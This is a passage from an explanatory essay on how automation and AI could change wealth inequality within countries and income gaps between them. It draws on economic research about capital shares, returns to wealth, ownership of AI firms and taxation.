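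The formula follows from counting the present value of a household's future wages as part of its wealth. This total wealth grows by (r − ρ)/σ a year until bad luck destroys the household's assets. Across the economy, a fraction p of all assets is lost this way each year. Assets bring in a fraction α of income, so they make up a fraction α of total wealth, and the yearly loss is pα of total wealth. The economy's capital stays constant only if growth replaces that loss, so (r − ρ)/σ must equal pα.

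With Moll and colleagues' values of 4.5% for p and 2 for σ, an increase in α from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the return by 0.9 percentage points. Lucky households' wealth then grows by 1.35% a year instead of 0.9%.

Faster growth makes very large fortunes more common. Economists measure this with a tail index, which here runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of the total is at the extreme top. In the model, the tail index is the growth rate of lucky households' wealth (pα) divided by the chance of losing it (p), which equals α. The p cancels out because a higher chance of loss ends more fortunes early but also makes the surviving ones grow faster.

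If everyone earns the same wage, a fraction 10^(−1/α) of households are at least ten times as rich as when they started, and the richest fraction q of households hold a share q^(1 − α) of total wealth.

| Net capital share (α) | Households with at least ten times their starting wealth | Top 1%'s share of total wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 1 in 2,200 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 100 | 10% |
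| 0.8 | 1 in 18 | 40% |
| 0.95 | 1 in 11 | 79% |

Total wealth looks very equal in the first rows because it includes future wages, which are the same for everyone. As the capital share approaches 100%, so does the top 1%'s share.

If households earned no wages, the formulas would no longer apply, because a household that lost everything would have nothing to start again with. If each family had a 4.5% chance of losing everything each year, only about 1% of families would still own anything after a century, and about 0.01% after two. Misfortunes that hit one family at a time would then concentrate wealth, unlike the world wars, which hit many rich families at once. Making fortunes safer would slow this concentration.

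### How much of the rise in inequality this explains

The simple model gives a tail index of about 0.2, far below the figure of about 0.7 in US income data. Moll and colleagues therefore add risky business capital that only about one household in 15 can own, and set its riskiness to match American incomes in 1980. They then let automation raise the capital share before depreciation from 34.5% to 42.8%, as it actually rose between 1980 and 2014. The tail index for income rises from 0.54 to 0.65. Higher returns account for most of this increase, raising the index to 0.63. The rest comes from investors putting more of their money into risky capital.

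Moll and colleagues describe this as about 75% of the measured increase in one place and roughly 70% in another. The model explains less of the rise in the top 0.1%'s share of income, a little over half. A tail index of 0.54 means that this group receives about 4% of all income, and 0.65 means about 9%, but its actual share peaked at 12% in 2007.

In Moll and colleagues' model, automation lowers incomes in the bottom half by 5–10% and raises those of the top 0.1% by 55%. If households supplied unlimited capital at the old return, the same automation would raise everyone's income by 10–18%. The supply of capital therefore matters as much as the technology. The researchers assume that raising the return by a tenth of a percentage point eventually brings in about 5% more capital, and they think the true response is probably weaker.

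The earlier calculation for the richest tenth held ownership fixed and shifted income from labor to capital. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, finds that this effect was small in 1980. The top 1% by income received 15.3% of capital income and 8.3% of labor income, so moving one percentage point of national income from labor to capital added only 0.07 points to their share. Each point would add more if capital income is now more concentrated. For example, if the top 1% received a third of capital income and a tenth of wages, each point would add 0.23 points.

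The exercise has several weaknesses:

- It attributes the whole fall in the labor share to automation. Higher markups or lower taxes on capital would have made the top tail thicker in the same way.
- It compares one long-run state with another. Inequality in the model changes much more slowly than it did in the United States after 1980.
- Wages contributed more to top incomes in reality than in the model. Depending on the data, capital income accounts for between 30% and 70% of income growth at the very top.

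The return on safe bonds has dropped a lot since 1980, which also seems to contradict the theory. Moll and colleagues reply that the rich mainly own businesses and often borrow to buy more, so lower interest rates can raise their returns. They estimate that the richest investors hold about $1.30 of business capital for each dollar of their own wealth. If businesses earn 8% and borrowing costs 2%, such an investor earns 9.8%. If the borrowing rate falls to 1%, the investor earns 10.1%.

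Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on rich investors' wealth has risen by 0.5–2 percentage points since the 1980s. The increase is 1.5–3.5 points after they adjust for economic growth, because a fortune has to grow as fast as the economy to keep its relative size. Much of this larger increase reflects slower growth, and automation isn't an obvious cause of that slowdown. If full automation made the economy grow much faster, the same adjustment would shrink the increase in returns instead of enlarging it.

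### Whether richer households save more

Wealth concentrates faster if the rich also save a larger fraction of their income. *Do the Rich Save More?* (Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, 2000) found that people with higher lifetime incomes save a considerably larger share of them. Lifetime income matters here because people who have one unusually good year tend to save much of the extra money, even if they aren't rich. Dynan and colleagues find more support for three explanations than for differences in patience alone: worries about future income and medical bills, the wish to leave an inheritance, and benefit rules that penalize poor households for having savings.

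Trammell and Patel also cite a 2016 study by Saez and Zucman to support the claim that the rich save more. That study inferred each wealth group's saving from the growth of the group's wealth, without tracking individual families as they moved between groups.

*Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* uses Norwegian records and finds that richer households don't save a larger fraction of their income, as saving is usually measured, but still accumulate more wealth because they keep assets that rise in value. Suppose one person earns $50,000 and saves $5,000. Another earns $500,000, saves $50,000, and owns shares that gain $500,000 in value. Both save 10% of their ordinary income. If the gain counts as both income and saving, the second person's saving rate is 55%.

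American evidence is less clear. Earlier studies disagree about whether the rich save more at all, according to *Do the Rich Really Save More?* (Llanes, Thompson and Volz, 2025). This Federal Reserve study uses household survey data and direct measures of lifetime earnings, and its results suggest that recent studies may have gone too far in claiming that the rich save more only because of capital gains.

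The forecast about automation depends on whether capital gains come from new investment or from higher prices for existing assets. When a company reinvests its profits in robots instead of paying dividends, its shareholders own more productive capital even if they never decide to save. But if the price of an existing beach house doubles, its owner becomes richer relative to other people without the economy gaining any machines.

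### Risk, skill and access

In *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (2020), Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues measured returns for the whole population of Norway from 2005 to 2015. Norway taxed wealth, so its tax records covered people's shares, homes, debts and private businesses. Annual returns for people at the 90th percentile of net worth were 18 percentage points higher than for people at the 10th before tax, and 10 points higher after tax.

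Debt explains much of that gap. Fagereng and colleagues subtract interest payments from the income on a person's assets, then divide by the value of the assets. Someone with $10,000 in the bank at 1% and a $50,000 loan at 3% therefore has a return of −14%. For financial wealth alone, the difference between the 10th and 90th percentiles was only 1.6 percentage points. The averages below give more weight to people who own more of each asset, and the medians show what a typical holding earned.

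| Asset | Average yearly return after inflation | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits and other safe assets | 0.8% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Shares and other risky financial assets | 4.2% | 4.2% | 25% |
| Housing | 4.9% | 4.4% | 7% |
| Private businesses | 10.4% | 0.5% | 52% |

Private businesses had by far the highest average return, but the typical one earned almost nothing. To get rich from private firms, an investor needs more than the ability to invest in them, and has to own one of the few that do extremely well or enough firms to include some of those few. The 10.4% average may also be too high, because tax records can understate what a business is worth, which makes its profits look larger relative to its value.

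Swedish data suggest that the rich earn higher returns mainly because they take more risk. *Rich Pickings?* (Bach, Calvet and Sodini, 2015) found that the top 1% earned about 4 percentage points a year more on their financial wealth than the median household, and that skill and inside information contributed little. The median household held 21% of its assets in risky investments, and the top 0.01% held 95%, according to Equitable Growth's *Risk, return, and skill in the portfolios of the wealthy*. The published version of *Rich Pickings?* (2020) concludes that returns explain most of the historical increase in the top groups' share of wealth.

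Fagereng and colleagues agree that risk matters but think it explains only part of why richer people earn higher returns. In Norway, richer people earned higher returns even after adjusting for how much those returns fluctuated. Some people also consistently earned more than others on insured bank deposits, which carry no risk. Banks paid higher rates on larger accounts, and some customers were probably better at finding good offers. The differences in returns linked to persistent personal traits were largest for private businesses, where talent should matter most.

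The two studies also measure returns differently. Bach and colleagues use the return that a standard model of financial markets predicts for each asset, so two people who own the same share are assigned the same return regardless of when they bought it. This makes the estimates more precise but leaves out any gains from good timing. Fagereng and colleagues use the returns people actually earned, which include the effects of timing but also more luck, because the data cover only 11 years.

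These explanations have different implications for an automated economy. Trammell and Patel expect human investing skill to stop mattering once AI makes the decisions, though richer investors could still buy better AI advice. Anyone can take more risk by buying an index fund, but a household with $5,000 and no wages can't afford to lose half of it. Access to the best investments depends on which companies sell shares to the public.

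### Access to private AI companies

Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. They attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets such as unpublished technology. Outsiders find these hard to value, and a company that explains them publicly may lose its advantage. A large investor can pay experts to examine the company privately, while a small investor can't and so will offer less for its shares. Extreme inequality could strengthen this trend, because companies go public to reach more investors and would gain little from doing so if a few people had nearly all the money.

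The 19% figure is a rough guide to how much small investors are missing. It is the value of shares in private corporations as a percentage of the assets of all nonfinancial corporations, so it can rise when investors value private firms more highly, even if no more firms stay private. It includes ordinary family companies as well as technology start-ups.

The leading AI developers did most of their early growing as private companies. Trammell and Patel point out that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in xAI, but an American with an ordinary retirement account couldn't. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, about 26% of it belonged to its nonprofit foundation rather than to any family, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Small investors therefore had some indirect access to OpenAI through Microsoft shares, but the poorer half of American households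 own only about 1% of stocks. If they hold Microsoft in the same proportion, their stake in OpenAI through it was at most about 0.3%.

The Next Web reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A listing lets small investors share in later gains but not in earlier ones. Suppose a company's value rises from $1 billion to $500 billion while it is private, then doubles after it lists. Ignoring new shares, $1,000 invested at the start becomes $1 million, while $1,000 invested at the listing becomes $2,000. But the company gains as many dollars in value after the listing as before it. If most of the profits from automation are still to come, and share prices don't yet fully reflect them, listings now could spread a lot of wealth. The main obstacle would then be that many households have no savings to invest.

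Starting a company has been another way to get access. Among Norwegians in the poorest tenth by net worth in 2004, 21% of business owners reached the richest tenth within 11 years, compared with 7% of the others. Some of the owners had low net worth only because they had borrowed heavily to start their firms. Even so, these figures support Trammell and Patel's view that new founders limit the dominance of old fortunes.

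### Households whose wealth is in their home

Housing has been a good investment in recent decades, especially for people with mortgages. In *Rich Pickings?*, Calvet and Bach find that average returns on net wealth in Sweden are U-shaped, with the lowest returns between the poorest and the richest households, because the middle class borrows to buy real estate. Borrowing raises returns when housing does well and lowers them when it does badly. A family with a $400,000 home and a $300,000 mortgage at 3% has a $100,000 stake. If the home returns 5%, including the rent the family saves, the family earns 11% on that stake. If the home returns 1%, the family loses 5%.

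Such families would fall behind if, as Trammell and Patel expect, companies gained much more from automation than homes did. Norwegian homeowners have on average 87% of their assets in housing, and Norwegians who own listed shares have about 5% of their wealth in them. Suppose a household without debt has $95,000 in a home that returns 2% a year and $5,000 in shares that return 10%. After 30 years it would have about $259,000, about a third of it from the shares. A household that put $100,000 into the same shares would have about $1.74 million.

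A family with an old fixed-rate mortgage would have some protection, because its payments wouldn't rise with interest rates. But higher rates would make homes harder for new buyers to afford, which would tend to lower the price of the family's home.

### How much of the gain innovators keep

All of this depends on the companies behind automation making large profits, which is far from certain. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created in the second half of the 20th century. Nearly all the rest went to buyers, through lower prices and better products. Trammell and Patel accept that this is the usual pattern. Most of the growth that railroads made possible, for example, went to people who bought and sold goods shipped by rail. But Trammell and Patel think developers of a new technology still tend to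 keep more than the average firm does.

Even a small share of the value AI creates could make a small group of people very rich. If AI created $10 trillion of value a year, 2% would be $200 billion a year, which could go to a few thousand people.

Competition between AI developers should help keep their share low. In December 2026, the best downloadable AI model was about three months behind the best public closed models, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Customers who are satisfied with three-month-old technology can use such a model, so developers can't charge them much more than it costs to run. But the lead could matter more in a contest such as financial trading, where a slight advantage can decide who wins. Developers can also use their best models themselves before releasing them.

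Low profits for innovators wouldn't prevent a high capital share. Nordhaus's estimate covers only profits above the ordinary return on capital. Suppose robots can make a pair of shoes for $10, and competition forces the price down from $50 to $10. Buyers save $40 and the innovator's extra profit disappears. But if nobody works anywhere in the supply chain, the remaining $10 all goes to the owners of robots, materials and land. In a fully automated economy, competition could therefore make people with even a small income much better off while owners received nearly all income.

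### Where the profits might collect

If AI developers compete away their profits, some of the money may go to their suppliers. Suppose developers sell a service for $100 that costs them $40 to provide. They all want to expand, but chip factories can't keep up with demand. Developers will bid up the price of chips until most of the $60 profit goes to chipmakers. As new factories open, chips get cheaper, and something else may become the bottleneck, such as electricity or sites with a connection to the power grid. Each shortage can make some owners rich, but most shortages last only until investors build more capacity.

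Shortages of land and natural resources can last much longer. But Trammell and Patel estimate that the owners of these resources receive only about 5% of world income, with few signs of an increase, so profits probably won't become concentrated among them soon.

Companies that already have the customers could also keep much of the profit from AI. If several AI models are about equally good, a firm with software that millions of businesses use every day can choose the cheapest model and keep its own prices high. Its advantage would last as long as customers found it difficult to switch to another product, but AI agents might make switching easier by moving a customer's data and rewriting its software.

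Inequality depends partly on which companies earn the profits, because their owners differ. The richest tenth of households own about nine tenths of stocks, so they receive most of the profits of listed chipmakers, although some of those profits also reach many retirement accounts. Profits at a private start-up go to far fewer people.

Ownership may affect the size of the economy as well. In Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, households earn

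return on wealth = return on productive capital + b × (profits from automation ÷ capital)

where b is the fraction of those profits that goes to domestic households. If capital earns 5% and the profits equal 4% of its value, households earn 9% when b is 1 and 6% when b is 0.25. In a scenario with narrow ownership, automation eventually lowers both consumption and the amount of capital, and in one with broader ownership it raises both. However, the first scenario also has faster obsolescence, more harm to low-skilled workers and smaller gains in productivity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ownership. Bayraktar presents these as scenarios, not estimates, and places the current US economy near the boundary between them.

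Profits can also go to a whole population. Norway invests its surplus oil revenue in a public fund, which in mid-2019 was worth about $190,000 per person, according to Fagereng and colleagues. The government can spend around 3% of the fund each year. Norwegians don't receive payments from the fund directly, so who benefits depends on whether the government uses the money for public services or tax cuts.

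## Inequality between countries

Norway could buy shares for its whole population because it had oil to sell. Most poor countries mainly have labor to sell, and the successful ones have caught up by selling it. Workers in a poor country usually produce little because they have bad equipment and outdated methods. If a factory owner imports modern sewing machines, or a foreign firm introduces better ways to run a warehouse, output per worker can multiply within a few years without anyone inventing anything. Rich countries already use the best methods, so they have to wait for new inventions to make similar gains.

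Investors also have a reason to put money where machines are scarce. Suppose two countries use the same technology, capital receives a third of income, and each worker in the poorer country has a tenth as much capital as a worker in the richer one. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1, output per worker in the poorer country is 46% of the richer country's, but an extra machine there earns 4.6 times as much.

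### The record of catching up

For most of the 20th century, poorer countries were not, on average, catching up with rich ones. Average income in the United States was 17 times India's in 1950 and nearly 30 times in 1990. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Subramanian and Sandefur, 2021) finds that poorer countries have been catching up on average since the mid-1990s, but slowly. According to the Center for Global Development, 65% of the 43 countries that counted as low-income in 1990 then grew faster than the rich-country average, as did 82% of middle-income countries. *Converging to Convergence* dates the catch-up from 2000 and attributes part of it to slower growth in rich countries.

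Trammell and Patel write that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years. On this evidence, they have done so for closer to 30, and cheap labor has never been enough by itself for a poor country to catch up. A country also needs schools, electricity and a government that lets firms operate.

The catch-up has since stalled in many places. In January, the World Bank (2026) reported that about one in four developing economies had lower income per person at the end of 2025 than in 2019. In June, the World Bank (2026) projected that by 2028, developing economies other than China and India will as a group have gone nearly a decade without narrowing the gap with rich countries. So AI is arriving at a time when much of the world has already stopped catching up.

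### When labor stops being an advantage

*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) argues that AI could stop or reverse convergence. The one development strategy that has worked very well in the past 50 years is to export simple manufactured goods that require a lot of cheap labor, then move on to more complex ones. South Korea did this after rejecting advice to concentrate on growing rice. If machines can sew shirts or answer customers' calls more cheaply than people in poor countries, those countries can no longer take the first step.

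Their model shows how a whole country could become poorer in absolute terms. World output is

Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

where K is capital, L is labor and α is capital's share of income. Poor countries supply labor, in the form of labor-intensive goods, and buy consumption goods in return. Automation raises α. Suppose it rises from 1/3 to 0.4, and the world has two units of capital per worker, measured so that the old and new technologies are equally productive at one unit. World output then rises by 4.7%, but wages fall by 5.7%. A country with no capital loses 5.7% of its income. Any country with less than about 45% of the world's average capital per worker loses something.

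The result depends on how much capital there is. With more than about 4.9 units of capital per worker, the same automation would raise wages, because replacing scarce workers with abundant machines would increase output so much. Korinek and Stiglitz also point out that the losses may be temporary. In the example, the return on capital rises by 26%, which encourages people to save. If they build more machines until the return falls to its original level, wages end up about 10% higher than before the automation. This recovery can fail if production needs scarce land or minerals, whose owners might take all the gains, or if the return on capital stays high, as Moll, Rachel and Restrepo assume.

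Within one country, the government could tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz see no institution that could do this across borders, and little political will to create one.

### Whether relative incomes would freeze

Under full automation, an economy's output depends almost entirely on how many machines it has. An extra machine earns the same in a country with few machines as in one with many, so poor countries no longer offer investors a higher return. If all countries also save the same fraction of their income, they grow at the same rate. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries' incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with.

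In the earlier example of two countries with the same technology, the poorer country's income would drop from 46% of the richer country's to 10%, and stay there. Most poor countries today also use worse methods, so their incomes are often already about as far behind rich countries' as their capital is. Full automation would mostly preserve that income gap rather than widen it.

Different saving rates could still change the ranking. If capital earns 20% a year, a rich country that saves 40% of its income grows by 8%, and a poor one that saves 60% grows by 12%. The poor country would close a tenfold gap in 63 years. But people who spend most of their income on food can't save 60% of it, and in Trammell and Patel's account richer people tend to save more. Bad roads or unreliable courts could also make machines less productive in poor countries, which would widen the gap.

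Ownership of the machines also matters. Trammell and Patel expect that robot factories could operate almost anywhere, even where nobody lives. A poor country could therefore have many factories and still have a poor population, because the profits would go to foreign owners. The country would receive rent for the land and whatever tax it could collect.

The arguments above concern full automation. So far, AI has affected jobs less in poor countries than in rich ones. Generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income countries, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. Though relatively few, the exposed jobs in poorer countries are important because call centers and back offices provide a growing share of middle-class work. On one large online platform, freelance jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in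 2025, mostly in occupations that AI can easily replace. Other studies found no measurable effect on outsourcing, or suggest that it could increase because AI makes the workers more productive.

### Why natural resources would help few countries

Oil, minerals and sunny land would still be useful in an automated economy. American firms are building data centers in the Gulf states because energy is plentiful there, not because of the local workforce. Nearly 90% of low-income countries export commodities, according to the World Bank, so selling natural resources might look like their way to catch up.

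However, owners of natural resources receive only 5% of world income, a figure Trammell and Patel take from Eden and Kuruc (2024). If the roughly 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries owned every natural resource on Earth and shared the income equally, each would receive about 6% of the world's average income. The same 5% could make a few small populations very rich, as oil already has. But many poor countries don't fully own their resources. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's, for example.

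AI could lower the share of income that natural resources earn. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that oil-saving technology could impoverish countries that sell oil to buy food, while exporters of rare earth metals might do well. The gains from a boom may not last, since governments have typically spent much of the extra revenue from high commodity prices within five years.

### Cheap expertise

AI could also help poor countries even if they own none of it. A free AI medical adviser could help a district with no doctor much more than a rich country that already has plenty. The World Bank argues that AI could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, because training enough doctors, teachers and agricultural experts takes generations.

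AI tools have already helped people in some developing countries. In Ghana, students who used Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones, for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a full extra year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each. In Bangladesh, AI analysis of eye images let clinics screen nearly 40% more patients a day for a complication of diabetes. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some farmers to invest up to a third more and saved others as much as $560. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that AI credit scoring in Mongolia has helped nearly 4,000 businesses borrow more than $70 million, an average of about $17,500 each.

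These are mostly small projects, and success in one place is weak evidence that a tool will work in another. A British system for assessing suspected COVID-19 patients became much less accurate on data from Viet Nam. An eye-screening tool rejected more than 20% of nurses' photographs because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training images. In Nigeria, an AI adviser trained on data from rich countries ordered far too many laboratory tests. According to the World Bank, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure whether it improved patients' health or the quality or efficiency of their care.

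Better health and schooling would raise living standards regardless of what happened to relative incomes. They would raise wages only while employers still needed workers, so education could help a country catch up during partial automation but would help much less under full automation.

### Who has the computers and who uses them

AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach poorer countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, while middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. UNDP counts 1.2 billion AI users, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. That sounds like equality, but developing countries have more than 80% of the world's people. In April 2025, the World Bank found these differences in the share of internet users who had adopted ChatGPT:

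| Country group | Share of internet users |
|---|---|
| High-income | nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle-income | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle-income | 4.7% |
| Low-income | 0.7% |

The gap among whole populations is even wider, because fewer people in poor countries are online. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and 89% of 10-year-olds in the region can't read a simple text.

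Computing capacity is even more unequal. Developing economies have less than a quarter of the world's data-center capacity, and the 24 poorest have less than 0.1%, according to World Bank figures in Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026). Five American companies plan to spend about $775 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital in 2026, more than Argentina's yearly output. A country can use AI without having its own data centers, but whoever owns the data centers receives the income from them and can cut off access.

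Developing countries supply about half of world exports of the products that go into AI systems. China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand are the largest exporters among them, while the poorest countries are mostly absent from that trade.

### Forecasts for the next decade

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study, simulates the world economy over ten years. It starts with a benchmark productivity gain, then scales it by each sector's exposure to AI and each country's preparedness and access to chips and data. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed, compared with 26% in low-income countries.

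| Scenario | World output after ten years | US output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Low productivity gains | +1.3% | +1.9% |
| High productivity gains | nearly +4% | +5.6% |

Advanced economies gain up to twice as much from AI as low-income countries. If poor countries have limited access to AI, the US gains more than three times as much as they do. Better preparation narrows the gap but does not close it.

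Differences of this size would widen the gap between countries only slowly. If US output rose by 5.6% over a decade and a poor country's by a third of that, the ratio of US output to the poor country's would grow by less than 4%. The pattern also follows partly from the model's assumption that less exposed and less prepared countries gain less. The model does not include unemployment.

Other estimates are much larger. UNDP says AI could add about 2 percentage points to annual growth once it is widely used, which would compound to about 22% over ten years. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, annual potential growth rises from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Both groups would grow faster, but developing economies would take about 56 years to halve the gap in total output, compared with about 25 years at the old rates. Incomes per person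 would converge even more slowly, because poor countries' populations are growing faster.

The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that AI could make nearly the same share of jobs more productive in developing countries (16.2%) as in rich ones (18.7%). It attributes about two thirds of the difference in productivity gains between the two groups to slower adoption in developing countries, which governments can do something about.

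The delay could itself harm poorer countries. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026), another IMF study, argues that when well-prepared countries adopt AI first, the cost of capital rises for everyone else, so poorer countries pay more to borrow before AI has made them more productive. It predicts that the resulting divergence will be temporary but possibly long. A temporary divergence is consistent with partial automation, in which latecomers can still copy the leaders and put their workers to better use.

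### National strategies and foreign shares

The World Bank advises poor countries to use existing AI tools first, adapt them to local languages and conditions, and leave building the most advanced models until much later, if ever. More than 80 countries had published national AI strategies by mid-2026, but only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest relying less on manufacturing and more on agriculture and services, and spending public money on things that employ many people, such as infrastructure and care. These plans are sensible as long as people's work remains valuable.

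In the June 2026 discussion with Patel, Trammell instead gave priority to owning part of the AI economy. A government could set up a sovereign wealth fund or subsidize its citizens' purchases of shares. Suppose a country with an average income of $1,500 invests $30 per person each year and reinvests the returns. At a 7% annual return, it has about $1,230 per person after 20 years, which earns $86 a year. At 30%, it has about $18,900 per person, which earns about $5,700 a year, nearly four times the original income. The fund would therefore pay the most in the future where people need it most. In the 30% case, starting five years later would leave the country with about a quarter as much at the end of the same 20 years.

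Even $30 per person is hard for a poor government to find. Government debt in developing countries has risen from under 40% of output in 2010 to over 70%, and a government that borrows at 10% to earn 7% loses money. Buying shares also leaves less money for electricity and schools, which would be a serious mistake if full automation took many decades. If investors already expect AI to be enormously profitable, the shares will also be expensive.

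A fund could also buy the wrong companies. Patel doubted that Nigeria owns much of Anthropic or SK Hynix, a Korean maker of memory chips, and thought that owning the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, might not be enough. Trammell was less worried, because listed firms still make up most of the value of American companies and the leading AI developers seem likely to go public. Imas said it depends on whether AI mostly enriches its users, as electricity did, or the companies that provide it, as social media did. If free models stay only months behind the best ones, firms everywhere can use them, and an ordinary index fund would capture much of the gain.

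Trammell would not give up on training, since AI may take longer than expected. Patel replied that many countries are poor partly because their schools are bad, so they are unlikely to become the best at retraining workers. Imas pointed out that poor countries sometimes skip a stage, as Nigeria did when it adopted mobile banking more widely than Germany.

Foreign shares also carry a political risk. A Nigerian fund that owned American data centers would be subject to American courts and to taxes set by politicians whom Nigerians can't vote out. Its claim would be weakest under full automation, because Nigeria would then have little that Americans needed.

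## Whether governments could and would redistribute

The default expectation assumes no major new redistribution, so it will come true only if governments can't redistribute much more than they do now or choose not to. Whether they can depends mostly on how owners of capital respond to taxes, and whether they choose to depends on who has political power once the economy no longer needs most people's work. That power also differs by country, since Americans can vote on how the United States taxes its data centers and Nigerians can't.

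### What governments could tax

Rich countries now raise most of their revenue from pay. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show how badly this would work if the labor share fell. In their model, the most that a tax on labor income can raise, as a fraction of output, is

L ÷ (1 + ε × L)

where L is the labor share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when their after-tax pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output at a labor share of 0.6, 26% at 0.3, and under 10% at 0.1. American governments collect about 25% of output in taxes. Once the labor share fell below about 0.29, they couldn't raise that much from pay at any tax rate.

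They would have to tax something else, and each alternative has its own gaps.

| Tax on | Who pays | Main economic cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or its income | Owners, whether or not they spend | Less saving, and investment moves abroad | Assets in countries that don't cooperate |
| Consumption | Anyone who spends, including from old fortunes | Little effect on saving if the rate never changes | Fortunes that owners don't spend |
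| Inheritances | Heirs | Probably less harm to saving than a yearly tax on capital | Wealth that never passes to an heir |
| Land and natural resources | Landowners | Almost none | About 95% of income |

Land is the easiest kind of capital to tax without doing harm, because landowners can't respond by making less of it. *Land is back, it should be taxed, it can be taxed*, by Bonnet, Chapelle and colleagues, presents a model in which the best system taxes land and leaves other capital untaxed. But owners of land and natural resources receive only about 5% of income, so even taxing away all of that income would raise about a fifth of what American governments now collect.

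Korinek and Lockwood would also tax other income that exceeds what people need to make an investment worthwhile, such as monopoly profits. Such income is hard to identify, though. Even a start-up that returns 100 times its investors' money may not have paid them more than they needed, since they may have invested only because one success could cover dozens of failures.

Inheritance taxes probably discourage saving less than most taxes on capital. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned to. They would tax large inheritances and subsidize small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. Mowshowitz objects in *Dos Capital* that very rich people in such a future may not die, which would leave no inheritances to tax.

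### Whether a tax on capital would hurt workers

Trammell and Patel propose a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, to keep ownership from concentrating. The tax would have to be worldwide because capital moves easily. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, the machines already there may have to stay, but the investor can put all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years; at 100% a year, this takes less than a year.

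Robot factories might even move to international waters or to space. Other countries can pressure a tax haven today because its economy is small. Under full automation, a haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

Albrecht thinks the tax would hurt workers even if every country adopted it, because people can also escape it by saving less. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they cut back until machines become scarce enough to earn that return again. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall.

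For example, suppose an economy produces $100, a third of which goes to capital, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1. Savers require a 5% return after tax, and capital doesn't wear out. If the government takes half of all capital income and gives it to workers, the return before tax must rise from 5% to 10%. For that to happen, the amount of capital must fall by 65%. Now suppose a fully automated economy also produces $100, and its robots return 20% a year however many there are.

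| | Wages | Transfers | Workers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly automated, no tax | $67 | $0 | $67 |
| Partly automated, with the tax | $47 | $12 | $59 |
| Fully automated, no tax | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Fully automated, with the tax (first year) | $0 | $50 | $50 |

In the partly automated economy, the tax makes workers worse off even though they receive all the revenue. In the fully automated economy, workers have no wages to lose, and owners keep accumulating because they still earn 10% after tax, twice what they require. A moderate tax won't stop accumulation as long as returns stay that far above what savers require. So Albrecht's reply is strong under partial automation but gets much weaker as the labor share nears zero. A government that adopted the tax too early could hurt the workers it was trying to help.

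The tax would still be expensive. Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026) quotes Tom Holden, who points out that taxing capital today lowers the level of output, but would lower its growth rate if capital were essentially the only input. If the robot owners save half of their after-tax income, the tax cuts growth from 10% to 5% a year. After 30 years the economy is a quarter of the size it would have been without the tax, although the transfers have grown to $216.

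### Taxing what people spend

Holden would tax consumption instead. The economist Basil Halperin, whom Albrecht cites, notes that governments could tax either consumption or land. A constant tax on consumption doesn't penalize saving. Suppose someone has $100 that can earn 10% a year. If a tax adds 50% to all prices, the money buys goods worth $66.67 before tax now or $73.33 next year, so waiting still brings 10% more. If the government instead takes half of capital income, waiting brings only 5% more. People with old fortunes also pay a consumption tax whenever they spend. Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect it to become the main tax as the labor share falls. They calculate that a rate of about 37.5% could replace all current American taxes.

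But a consumption tax raises little from rich people while they save nearly all their income. The owner of $1 trillion in the earlier example spent only $20 million a year. If a tax doubled the price of everything and the owner kept buying the same things, it would raise $20 million, or $20,000 for each of the 1,000 other households. A 1% tax on the owner's income would raise $1 million for each. In theory the government collects its share when someone spends the fortune, but a family could put that off for centuries, or until a government lowers the rate. *Consumption Taxes and the Constitution* (2026) also argues that consumption taxes are unlikely to be a satisfactory response to inequality. They have a legal advantage in the United States, where it is unclear whether the Constitution allows a federal wealth tax.

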